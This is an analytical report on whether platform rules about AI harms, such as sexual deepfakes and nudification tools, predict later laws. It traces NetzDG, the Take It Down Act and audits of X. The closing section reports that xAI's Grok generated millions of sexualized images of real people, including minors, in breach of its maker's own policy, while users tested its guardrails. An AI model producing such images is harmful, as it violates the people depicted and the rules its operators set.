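# Do private platform rules on AI harms predict the laws that follow?

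## Platform rules, laws and what it would mean for one to predict the other

Platform rules are the conditions that online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok set on what people may post. The companies enforce these rules themselves by removing or labeling posts, banning accounts or cutting off income. Legislatures write laws on many of the same subjects. Both platforms and legislatures have turned to harms that AI makes easier to cause: fake sexual images of real people, false videos of politicians, bots that pass for humans, unlabeled AI-made posts, and machine-written spam. Many of the fake images and videos are deepfakes, which are pictures, audio or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

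A company can write a rule faster than a parliament can pass a law, so the rule often comes first and might help an observer predict the law. Lawmakers could copy the rule, decide that it makes a law unnecessary, or find that it has only delayed them.

### How a company makes, changes and enforces a rule

*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) reconstructs the early history of platform rulebooks from internal documents and interviews with the people who wrote them. In mid-2006, a team of ten at YouTube judged violations of the terms of service from a single page of bullet points. By that autumn, the page had grown into a six-page booklet. As uploads multiplied and the company moved the work to outside contractors, YouTube replaced broad standards with narrow instructions and lists of exceptions. Dave Willner led a similar change at Facebook. He wrote most of its first full rulebook, roughly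 15,000 words, in 2009, and by 2018 the internal version ran to more than eighty pages. Willner wanted every moderator to reach the same decision. Forty people told to delete racist speech would disagree about what counted, so a rule had to name something anyone could see, such as "delete photos with orange hats in them."

A company can change its platform rules without a vote or hearing. Klonick examined two successive Facebook rulebooks, and each opened with a list of amendments, on matters from threats to altered photographs. The internal rules also changed much more often than the public ones, so the date on a public page can be well after the practice changed.

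Governments, the press, civil society groups and users all press platforms to change their rules. Women whose breastfeeding photographs Facebook had removed campaigned in the media and on the site, and the company changed its criteria for removal, partly in response. Governments sometimes get content removed under a platform's own rules. When India demanded in 2012 that Twitter take down accounts it blamed for stirring up religious dissent, Twitter removed about half of them, saying they broke its rule against impersonation.

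Enforcement is mostly private as well. Software blocks known illegal images before they appear, users flag much of the rest, and moderators judge the flagged posts against the rulebook. Penalties escalate from removing the post to temporarily suspending the account to banning it.

### Where a statute differs

A legislature writes a statute in public, by a fixed procedure, and the statute binds everyone in its territory, including companies. A platform rule binds the users of one service, usually across many countries, because they accepted the terms when they signed up. The company writes the rule, judges breaches and punishes them. American law gives companies wide freedom to make and enforce such rules. Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and Congress passed it partly to encourage them to remove offensive material.

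Companies can therefore forbid much that American lawmakers cannot. According to the online legal journal Jotwell's review of Klonick's article, the Constitution lets government punish fraud, true threats and infringement of intellectual property, but not most harassment, hate speech or falsehood. Lawmakers could not copy a company's ban on false posts into law unchanged, even if the ban were popular.

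People will notice the difference between a platform rule and a law most when they try to appeal a penalty. Someone charged under a statute can go to an independent court, which may strike down the statute. A Facebook user in 2018 could appeal the loss of a profile or page but not the removal of a single post, and Facebook's own staff decided the appeal. Meta, Facebook's owner, later set up an outside Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in 2021.

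The European Union made appeal a legal right. Under its Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, users can challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then before an outside body. In two years, users contested 165 million decisions inside the platforms (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and platforms reversed almost 50 million, or about 30% (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). The outside bodies must be independent and must work free or for a nominal fee (Hughes, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, 2026). They handle far fewer cases. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, they had just over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, and platforms lost 52% of them. Eder, Russo and colleagues found that problems with platform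 participation and information-sharing limit what these bodies can do (*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*).

The same Act requires platforms to tell users whether a removal is based on the law or on the platform's own terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports earlier research which found that most of these explanations cite only a breach of the terms. So even where a law exists, an outsider often cannot tell whether a platform is obeying it or following its own preferences.

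### What platforms say about AI content

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, surveyed the rules of 40 popular social media platforms. They took 20 from an earlier study of moderation rules and 20 from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025 they searched terms of service, help pages, newsrooms and company blogs, and a scraper collected 2,518 pages that mentioned AI. Two researchers checked the material by hand and kept 431 passages from 361 pages, covering 29 platforms.

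Twenty-seven of the 40 platforms (67.5%) had explicit rules on the AI content that users make or share. The other 13 relied on their general rules. Gao and colleagues sorted the rules into six types, and most platforms had more than one type.

| Type of rule | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI material | 25 |
| Require, encourage or add labels on AI content | 18 |
| Give users tools and guidance for recognizing or filtering AI content | 17 |
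| Control what the platform's own AI tools produce and how users share it | 14 |
| Limit earnings from AI content | 6 |
| Restrict AI content as such, even when it is otherwise harmless | 5 |

The most common type of rule adds very little to what a platform already banned. SoundCloud, for example, added the words "including through artificial intelligence" to a rule against impersonation. Such a rule is hard to date because the ban on the conduct may be years older than the mention of AI. Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content or a related term, and their definitions varied. TikTok counts anything generated or modified by machine learning, while Pixiv, a Japanese art site, counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. Only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal to people whose human-made work had wrongly received an AI label.

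Google funded the study and employs one of its authors, and the sample includes Google's YouTube. This matters less for a count of public pages than it would for a judgment of how well platforms behave, and Gao and colleagues have released the pages as a dataset. The more serious limit is that the data are a single snapshot from spring 2025. The snapshot does not establish when companies adopted their rules, so it cannot show whether a rule came before a law. A published rule also does not prove that anyone enforces it.

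### Draft, substitute or delay

A platform rule is a **draft** if a later law adopts its content. Good evidence would be a law that repeats the rule's definitions, exceptions or deadlines, together with a legislative record in which lawmakers refer to the rule. A rule is not a draft if the law came first or if the two texts differ on most points.

Shared wording alone cannot show which of two texts copied the other, and both may derive from a third. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counted runs of five, eight and ten identical words across official guidance documents, so its charts do not show the direction of influence. Of the American states that require private insurers to treat remote medical care on a par with in-person visits, 41% use the same phrase. *How Do Regulations and Technology Affect Service Allocation and Market Structure?* (2024) treats that as a sign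 of common drafting sources; a trade association had circulated model text for such laws.

A rule is a **substitute** if it serves the purpose of a law, so that none follows. Evidence for this would include steady enforcement, a shrinking harm, and lawmakers who considered a bill and cited the rule as their reason for dropping it. Poor enforcement would count against it, as would a law that passes anyway. The absence of a law shows little, since most bills fail for routine reasons. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a review of legislation on the disclosure of AI content, found that 7 of 43 bills became law. Most of the rejected bills lapsed because the legislative session ended.

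A rule is a **delay** if it postpones a law that eventually passes. Evidence for a delay would be a bill that stalls after a company announces a rule, with legislators citing the announcement, and then passes a session or two later. If bills move at their usual pace whatever companies promise, that would be evidence against a delay. Experiments on voluntary rules can test part of the mechanism, which is whether a company's promise weakens the demand for legislation. Until a law passes, a delay looks the same as a substitute, so classifying a harm that has a platform rule but no law means guessing whether a law will follow.

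A German case shows how the roles can overlap. *The Politics of Platform Regulation* (Gorwa, 2024) traces it through interviews and internal government documents. In September 2015, justice minister Heiko Maas announced a task force on illegal hate speech with Facebook, which Google and Twitter also joined. That December, the companies promised to remove illegal posts within 24 hours of a report. In July 2016, testers from a German child-protection body checked a small sample and found that Facebook had deleted about 46% of the illegal posts that users reported, YouTube 10% and Twitter 1%. Maas presented a bill in March 2017, and the Network Enforcement Act took effect on 1 January 2018.

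The pledge clearly served as a draft of the law, since the officials who wrote the bill built on the task force's framework, including the 24-hour limit. It failed as a substitute for the law. Whether the companies used it to delay legislation is harder to judge. One member of the governing coalition told Gorwa that they were doing "whatever they could to avoid regulation totally", but Maas had chosen the voluntary route himself, in line with a German tradition of supervised self-regulation. *A Decade of Regulating Tech Giants* (Neudert, 2025), which draws on interviews with 93 insiders across three countries, also traces the law to what the German state saw as corporate inaction. If that is right, a weak platform rule may be a better sign of a coming law than a strong one.

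### Three dates and six elements

Comparing cases requires the same three dates for every rule and law: when it was announced, when it took effect, and when it was first enforced. A law counts as announced on the day it is signed or finally adopted. The date a bill is introduced is also useful, since a company may react to it. For platform rules, the date of first enforcement is usually the hardest to find, because platforms rarely publicize the first post they remove under a new rule.

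The lead time is the number of months from a platform rule to the first comparable law, and it is negative when the law came first. Both dates should be of the same kind. Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German task force that their measures would be working by mid-2016, and the Act took effect in January 2018, so the lead is about 18 months. Counting from the companies' announcement instead would mix two kinds of date and give more than 24 months.

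Six elements describe the content of a rule or law: what it covers, who bears the duty, what triggers the duty, what that person or company must do, what is exempt, and who enforces it and with what penalty. *AI Watermarking* similarly compares disclosure bills on six parameters of its own. The table applies these elements to the German Act and to an early Facebook rule on threats that Klonick describes.

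| Element | Facebook's rule on threats | Germany's Network Enforcement Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Credible threats of violence | Posts that break any of a long list of criminal provisions |
| Who bears the duty | The user who posts | The largest platforms |
| Trigger | Usually a flag from another user | A complaint about a post |
| Required action | Removal, if the post specifies any three of time, place, method and target | Removal within 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise within 7 days |
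| Exemptions | Vague threats, such as one to blow up the planet | Smaller platforms |
| Enforcement | Facebook, by removal, suspension or ban | The German state, by fines of up to 50 million euros for systemic failures |

Both texts deal with dangerous speech, but Facebook's rule binds the speaker, while the German law binds the company. A legislature that borrows from a platform may well take only some elements, such as a definition or a removal procedure, and put the duty on someone else. Whether the law copied the rule therefore has to be judged separately for each element.

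### Coming first without being the cause

If a platform bans some kind of content in March and a legislature does the same in November, the ban may have had no effect on the law. One scandal could have prompted both, with the company acting faster. The press coverage and public campaigns that Klonick found behind changes in platform rules also influence politicians. To separate a rule's influence from the scandal's, we could look at a similar scandal over a harm that no platform had a rule on and see whether a law followed.

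Governments can also respond differently to the same scandal. After a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's government led a voluntary international pledge on terrorist content, while neighboring Australia imposed regulation. Gorwa attributes such differences mainly to domestic politics, including elections, determined politicians and the number of points at which opponents can block a bill. If a company applies the same rule worldwide, that rule cannot be used to predict which countries will legislate.

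A company that expects a law may adopt a rule early, to spread the cost of compliance or to influence the law's text. The rule then predicts the law quite well, but the expected law caused the rule. A rule that appears weeks after a bill's first hearing is more likely to have been adopted for this reason than one that appears before any legislator has raised the subject.

### Why a hit rate needs a base rate

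Suppose, using invented numbers, that platforms have rules on eight of ten AI harms. Laws later follow on five of those eight harms, or 62.5%, and on one of the two harms without a platform rule, or 50%. Reporting only the 62.5% would make the rules look more predictive than they are, because the difference between the two rates is just 12.5 percentage points. Even that difference is weak evidence, since one law more or less in the group of two would move its rate to 100% or zero. If the six laws had fallen on the ten harms at random, five or more of them would have landed among the eight with rules two times out of three.

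The choice of what to count matters just as much. In *AI Watermarking*, 7 of 43 bills succeeded, a base rate of about 16%. If ten separate legislatures each consider one such bill, and each bill has that chance independently of the others, the probability that at least one passes is about 83%. In a country with fifty state legislatures, it is therefore easy to predict correctly that a law will follow somewhere, even without a platform rule. Forecasting the legislature, the year and the main elements of the law is much harder, so a platform rule that improved such a forecast would be evidence that platform rules help predict laws.

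## Sexual deepfakes: from website bans in 2018 to a 48-hour removal law

Sexual deepfakes put a real person's face or likeness into pornography. They are one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person, real or fabricated, shared without that person's consent. Several large platforms banned sexual deepfakes in early 2018. American states began passing laws on them in 2019, and a federal law followed in 2025. That leaves about seven years in which to see what the company rules achieved without a federal law.

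### Five bans in about a week

In December 2017, reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, found a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who was using machine learning to put celebrities' faces on porn performers. His admirers started a forum for the videos, r/deepfakes. In early January another user released FakeApp, a program that made such videos far easier to produce, and within weeks the forum had about 90,000 subscribers.

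Pornhub told Motherboard on 6 February 2018 that it would remove deepfakes. Its terms already barred non-consensual content, which it said included "revenge porn, deepfakes or anything published without a person's consent or permission". Twitter said it would suspend the accounts that first posted such videos and any account devoted to spreading them. The chat service Discord and the GIF host Gfycat also announced bans. Reddit had not yet acted when TNW published *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) on 7 February. *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), published by Vice, reported that Reddit closed r/deepfakes at about one o'clock that afternoon.

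Reddit announced, applied and enforced its revised rule on the same day. According to The Mary Sue's *Reddit Bans Deepfake Pornography, Which Superimposes Famous Faces Onto Bodies*, the rule covered nude or sexual images of people "apparently created or posted without their permission, including depictions that have been faked." Reddit created it by splitting an older rule on involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors into two separate rules.

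The company also closed r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, where users had for years used Photoshop to paste famous faces onto porn performers. Reddit had evidently tolerated faked pornography until the AI version made the news. In comments that DW collected in *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018), one user complained that the company had started enforcing its rules only because of the attention on deepfakes, and the timing is consistent with that complaint.

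### From Virginia to Congress

Virginia was one of the first states to act. From 1 July 2019, about 17 months after Reddit's rule, its law made it a misdemeanor to distribute "falsely created" explicit images of someone without their consent, with up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine (Howard and Shapiro, 2020, *Dealing with deepfakes*).

California and Virginia based their sexual deepfake laws on existing laws about real images. The first draft of California's bill, AB 602, would have made it a crime to distribute "deceptive videos" that would embarrass or defame the person shown. After a state Assembly committee objected on free-speech grounds, the sponsors rewrote the bill to follow California's revenge porn law, which deals with real images. The final version lets victims sue for up to $150,000. Virginia had earlier added the words "falsely created" to an offense that already covered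 real images.

Reddit, Pornhub, Virginia and California each had a rule against sharing real intimate images without consent and extended it to fakes. They could have done this without copying one another, so the overlap between Reddit's wording and Virginia's is weak evidence that the platform rule served as a draft. States had been passing laws on real intimate images since about 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). If those laws count as comparable, the law came before the platform rules.

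By 2024, 48 states had laws on intimate images, and ten had laws against people who make and share sexual deepfakes. Congress was slower. A 2018 Senate bill against malicious deepfakes expired when the session ended, and a 2019 House bill that would have required watermarks on them never left committee. In January 2020, Howard and Shapiro thought a federal law with real remedies for victims was still remote. Congress did give victims of intimate-image abuse a right to sue in 2022, but the text did not mention fakes, and it is unsettled whether the law covers them. Two more bills on intimate images, the SHIELD Act and the DEFIANCE Act, failed in 2023 and 2024.

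The Take It Down Act moved through Congress quickly by comparison. The Senate passed it on 13 February 2025 and the House on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Its criminal provisions applied immediately, 87 months after Reddit's rule took effect. Platforms had a year to prepare for their own duties, which began on 19 May 2026, 99 months after the rule.

The seven-year gap is hard to blame on the platforms. The 2018 and 2019 bills covered deepfakes of every kind, which made them harder to pass than a bill on sexual images, and most bills fail anyway. However, Howard and Shapiro report that federal lawmakers were publicly urging platforms to enforce against deepfakes more strictly. That might mean Congress was relying on the companies, or equally that members with a stalled bill had few other options.

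### The texts side by side

The Act makes it a crime to post the images and requires platforms to remove them. These provisions work quite differently, so the table gives each its own column.

| Element | Reddit's rule (2018) | Virginia's law (2019) | Federal crime (2025) | Federal removal duty (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nude or sexual images of any person, including fakes | Nude or sexual images, including "falsely created" ones | Real intimate images, and fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones | Intimate images of an identifiable person; regulators include fakes |
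| Who bears the duty | Users and forums | The person who distributes the image | The person who publishes it online | Sites and apps that mainly host users' posts, or that trade in such images |
| Trigger | Apparent lack of permission | Distribution without consent, with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | For adults, knowing publication without consent that is meant to cause harm or does cause it | A signed, written request from the person shown or a representative |
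| Required action | Do not post | Do not distribute | Do not publish or threaten to publish | Remove within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Exemptions | Images shared with permission | Images shared with consent | Matters of public concern; images the person chose to expose in public or commercially; some good-faith disclosures, for example to police | Email, broadband providers, and sites that mainly carry their own content |
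| Enforcement | Reddit, by banning users and forums | State prosecutors: up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine | Federal prosecutors: up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor | Federal Trade Commission: up to $53,088 per violation |

The federal crime keeps only two ideas from Reddit's rule, that fakes count and that consent decides the matter, and it covers fewer fakes. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a fake is a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual." Many of the crude Photoshopped images on r/CelebFakes would probably fail that test. A Reddit user quoted by DW had asked what the problem was if the pictures were clearly fake. Reddit banned such pictures anyway, but the federal crime does not cover them.

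The law added penalties that no company can impose. Federal courts can imprison people convicted under it and must order them to pay restitution and forfeit the material. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, punishable by up to 18 months in prison if the person shown is an adult and 30 months if they are a minor. For platforms, the main change is the 48-hour removal deadline. Reddit's 2018 rule restricted what users could post but did not require Reddit to do anything.

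The removal duty also has a much lower threshold than the crime. A prosecutor has to prove harm or intent to harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. Someone asking for removal doesn't have to prove either, but must provide a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a short statement of a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent.

It is somewhat unclear whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on legal questions, notes that the criminal provisions mention "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal provisions mention only the first. A court could conclude that Congress left deepfakes out of the removal duty. However, the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, and its full title refers to "technological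 deepfakes", so including them seems the more natural reading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also takes this view in its 2026 notice to businesses, which says the duty covers images "real or fake".

### Where the removal procedure came from

Congress had three models to choose from: the platforms' own reporting forms, the notice system in copyright law, and the existing laws on real intimate images.

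Platforms had reporting forms years before any federal duty. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) examined how people could report both real images and deepfakes on social networks, image and video hosts, forums and pornographic sites. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) describes the Act's removal provisions as partly codifying what platforms already did, citing a voluntary scheme from 2021 for removing reported intimate images and the copyright systems that almost every platform runs.

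The wording of the Act, though, comes mostly from copyright law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner who finds stolen work online sends the site a notice. A site that promptly removes the work is protected from copyright suits, and one that ignores the notice risks heavy damages, because Section 230 does not shield platforms from intellectual property claims. Both statutes require notices to include a physical or electronic signature, contact details, a statement of good-faith belief, and information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the material.

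The removal law matches the copyright statute most closely in the clause that protects a platform when it removes something by mistake. In both, the clause covers "good faith disabling of access to, or removal of, material", mentions "facts or circumstances" that make the violation apparent, and applies "regardless of whether" the material turns out to be unlawful. Two drafting teams would not write that sentence independently, and the copyright text is 27 years older.

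The Act takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" directly from the 2022 law that let victims sue, which Congress wrote mainly with real images in mind. Platforms could therefore have influenced, at most, the clause on identical copies. A DMCA notice covers only the specific copy it identifies, but platforms had already been using hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint so that software can recognize the same file if it is uploaded again. Meta says it was the first company to use hashing against intimate images of adults. The clause resembles that practice more than anything in copyright law, although this does not prove that Congress took the idea from platforms.

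Congress also left several parts of the copyright system out of the Take It Down Act: the statements under penalty of perjury in a DMCA notice, the counter-notice a user can send to get material restored, and the right to sue anyone who knowingly files a false notice. Most objections to the act concern these omissions.

Since the Act passed, it has also influenced the platforms. X now has an option labeled for reports under the Act, and Playboy's removal page repeats the four parts of a valid request almost item by item.

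### What the rules achieved without a law

For the 2018 bans to work as substitutes for a law, platforms with bans would have had to take down deepfakes that victims reported. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an audit of X, formerly Twitter, is the best direct test of whether this happened. At the time, X prohibited sexual deepfakes in its written policy and promised to suspend the original poster immediately and permanently.

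The team used an AI model to generate nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They checked each face with facial-recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure it did not resemble a real person. Ten new X accounts each posted all five pictures once, for 50 posts in total. Posing as the women, the researchers reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 through its copyright form, then tracked the posts for 21 days.

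X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, the quickest after about 13 hours. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity. X temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted the copyright group, but it neither penalized nor messaged the five that posted the other group, despite its promise of permanent suspension.

The design has weaknesses. The 50 posts were copies of five pictures, and X handled the copyright reports in batches, so there were fewer than 25 independent decisions. The copyright reports also had longer text, because X had asked for more information in a trial run, and the team sent them a week later than the others. The posts averaged only about eight views, and a platform might reasonably give such images low priority, but the copyright group's posts were just as obscure. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a split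 of 25 to 0.

The audit tested only X, in 2024, under an owner who had made free speech a priority, so it can't show how other companies handled reports or what happened in later years. Still, X was one of the five services that banned sexual deepfakes in 2018, and six years later that ban did little for a victim who used the reporting form. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), which draws on interviews with 13 victims, suggests that the problem extends to other platforms. It describes reporting as "hostile, opaque, and ineffective".

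Li, who led the audit, told the University of Michigan that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," as Hindi reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026). The first half of that claim needs qualifying. *A Law of One's Own* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, followed 70,502 web addresses that people had reported under the DMCA for hosting intimate images. Only 4% were gone from the host site within 48 hours, and more than half were still up after 60 days. Most of the reports came from performers protecting commercial work, so victims' own cases may have gone better or worse. But the notices relied on the same law as those X obeyed within a day. X probably complied faster because it is a large American company with a lot to lose in court, while many of the other sites are small or operate abroad.

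Copyright was also a poor fit for victims. It normally belongs to whoever took the picture, who may be the abuser, and the person shown in a deepfake did not make it. Under the DMCA, the platform also passes the victim's name and contact details to the user who posted the image. Li's group argued from both studies that victims needed a dedicated law.

Later checks have mostly looked at reporting forms, not at whether platforms remove the images. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* (2026) describes three rounds of checks on 16 platforms between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, all except Apple had some way to report a sexual deepfake. Some were hard to find, and Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months.

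*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting screens of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. It found that the platforms defined the abuse differently and that most kept a reported image visible while deciding what to do about it. A platform can leave the image up for two days and still comply fully with the 48-hour rule, but a post gets most of its attention online within about 30 hours.

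### Enforcement since May 2026

The week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC (2026) announced that it had begun enforcing the Act and opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that ignores a valid removal request or has no process for making one.

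The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. According to the FTC's announcement, the companies appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. The FTC warned each company of fines of up to $53,088 per violation, but said the letter was not a formal finding. The Act names no sum, and the figure comes from the general penalties in the Federal Trade Commission Act. Prosecutors used the criminal provisions too. By mid-June the US Attorney's office in Brooklyn had announced two arrests, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Orrick.

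The agency then publicized the system. A September alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), explains what to do if an image is still online after 48 hours. In October, the agency announced a December event for librarians, who often help people with such problems.

It is harder to tell whether the Act has reduced the harm. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three forums that host sexual deepfakes, from November 2024 to September 2025. In that period the House passed the Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites of its kind, shut down, citing the loss of a service provider. The study used posting in other pornographic sections of the same forums to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without these two events. Actual posting was at or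 above that estimate on all three forums, and requests for new deepfakes also rose.

The study cannot separate the effect of the Act from that of the shutdown, which probably sent some MrDeepfakes users to the other forums. On one forum, the rise began before either event. More importantly, the data end almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so they cannot show the effect of the removal duty. They are evidence only that a new criminal law did not by itself deter people who post on these sites. Large platforms still had the problem too. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) estimates that in February and March 2026, about 3% of the X conversations in which the chatbot Grok generated an image produced sexualized images of real people.

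### Do fast removals invite abuse?

Critics warned while the bill was in Congress that people would use it to remove lawful posts, because a platform with 48 hours to decide would find it cheaper and safer to remove whatever anyone complained about. A platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks a fine of $53,088. If it wrongly removes one in good faith, the Act protects it from being sued and gives the user who posted the image no right to appeal. The Act also sets no specific penalty for making a bad-faith request.

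Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that she worried most about transgender people, sex workers who post consensual images, and political speech. Critics could point to Trump's remark to Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to go easier on platforms close to the administration, especially X. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, called the removal provisions "highly susceptible to abuse", as Harlan and colleagues report.

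SWGfL, a British online-safety charity that supports the Act, calls it landmark legislation because it gives victims an enforceable right to a response within 48 hours. Speed matters more here than in most disputes about content because a post does most of its damage in the first day or two. Supporters also point out that the Act covers only intimate images, so a request to remove an article or a joke about a politician would be invalid. Techdirt concedes that even bikini pictures technically fall outside the definition. But these limits prevent wrongful removals only if platforms check the requests, and critics argue that platforms have little reason to do so.

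Copying the DMCA's counter-notice process would have put victims at risk. A site that receives a counter-notice generally restores the material within about two weeks unless the copyright owner goes to court. Applied to intimate images, that rule would let an abuser get a picture restored by sending a standard notice, and the victim would have to pay for a lawsuit to stop it. Congress could have kept the DMCA's penalty for knowingly false requests with less risk to victims. Platforms can also offer their own appeals, and Orrick advises them to tell both the requester and the poster what they decided.

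Other critics think the Act requires too little. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* (2026) argues that the Act's vague duties let companies do the minimum needed to avoid FTC action. Orrick agrees that "reasonable efforts" to find copies is unclear. The duty covers only identical copies, so a victim has to file a new request for each slightly different fake, which an AI tool can produce in seconds. Li told Hindi that the law leaves victims to search for the images, document them and start again when they reappear.

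The Act does not require platforms to publish any figures, so nobody outside the companies can yet say how often abusive requests succeed or genuine ones fail. Techdirt asks platforms to add figures to the transparency reports that many already issue, including how many requests they received, how many they refused and how many images they later restored. The share of removed images later restored would be a rough guide to abuse, but only on platforms that let users appeal.

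Courts may have to settle part of the dispute first. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images, most of them under strict scrutiny, the toughest test US courts apply to laws that restrict speech. Those laws punish the person who shares an image and have no removal procedure, so the rulings offer little guidance on the 48-hour duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not mention Section 230. If the FTC sued a platform, the platform could argue that Section 230 still protects it, and the FTC could reply that the newer law overrides the older one for these claims.

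## Tools that undress people in photographs

Laws on sexual deepfakes, including the Take It Down Act, mostly deal with people who share an image and sites that carry it. Nudification tools are used earlier, to make the fake nude, whether or not anyone posts it. To regulate these tools, a legislature has to decide whether making such an image in private is already a harm, and how far a company must go to stop customers from misusing a general image editor.

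### Who had banned the tools before 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and runs X. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in the version dated 2 January 2025, barred users from depicting "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and from sexualizing children. Both items were examples under a general instruction to comply with the law, so xAI was presenting its rule as a reminder of legal duties that users already had. The wording also left a gap, since a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic.

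By 2026 the company had a more direct clause. Its *Acceptable Use Policy*, now issued under the name SpaceXSI, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had a broader ban on "non-consensual intimate content" from October 2025.

App stores also had rules, which applied to software suppliers. Google Play's developer policy barred apps that claim to undress people or see through their clothes, even if the developer called the app a prank. Apple relied on a more general ban on overtly sexual or pornographic material. In May 2024, Google stopped accepting ads for services that make sexual deepfakes. Meta also banned such ads, and in June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind a set of apps called CrushAI, in Hong Kong. Meta accused the company of repeatedly evading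 ad checks on Facebook and Instagram.

The tools remained easy to get despite these bans. In February 2026 Jessica Hanson, a Minnesota state representative, told a committee that the apps were "readily available in nearly every app store". RAINN, which runs the national sexual assault hotline, told Minnesota lawmakers that the apps advertised on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". It also reported more than 24 million users in one month, and 200 million visits to sixteen nudification websites in the first half of 2024. These figures come from an advocacy group, and visits include repeat visits, but they would be hard to explain if stores and ad sellers had enforced their bans well.

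### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X began letting users alter real photographs with Grok. According to Newswav, they could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions. Within days, Grok had also created and published pictures of minors in minimal clothing. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described this as an apparent violation of xAI's own policy. That policy set conditions for users, but here the company's own product made and posted the images.

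The best-known measure of the episode comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a British nonprofit, which published it on 22 January. With the help of AI, the Center classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million in 11 days, or 190 a minute. It also reports that the Center found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

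Sampling error hardly affects the 3 million estimate, because with a sample of 20,000 images the 65% is accurate to within about one percentage point. The figure for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The larger uncertainty is what the 3 million images show. "Sexualized" is a wider category than nude, and viewers can't tell from a finished picture whether the person in it is real or agreed to it. Some of the images presumably show invented people, so the 3 million is not a count of victims.

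The New York Times (2026) separately analyzed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. The Decoder gives a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Newswav reports that the Center's figure for women was almost two million in eleven days. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the scale is right, although both teams used AI to sort the images.

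X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, 11 days after launch, and on 14 January added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. The first change may not have worked. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported on 1 February that people without a subscription could still use the feature. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after X had restricted the feature. Fontana and colleagues' estimate of about 3% for February and March suggests that the restrictions helped, but it counts conversations and includes only real people, so the difference between it and the Center's 65% doesn't measure their effect.

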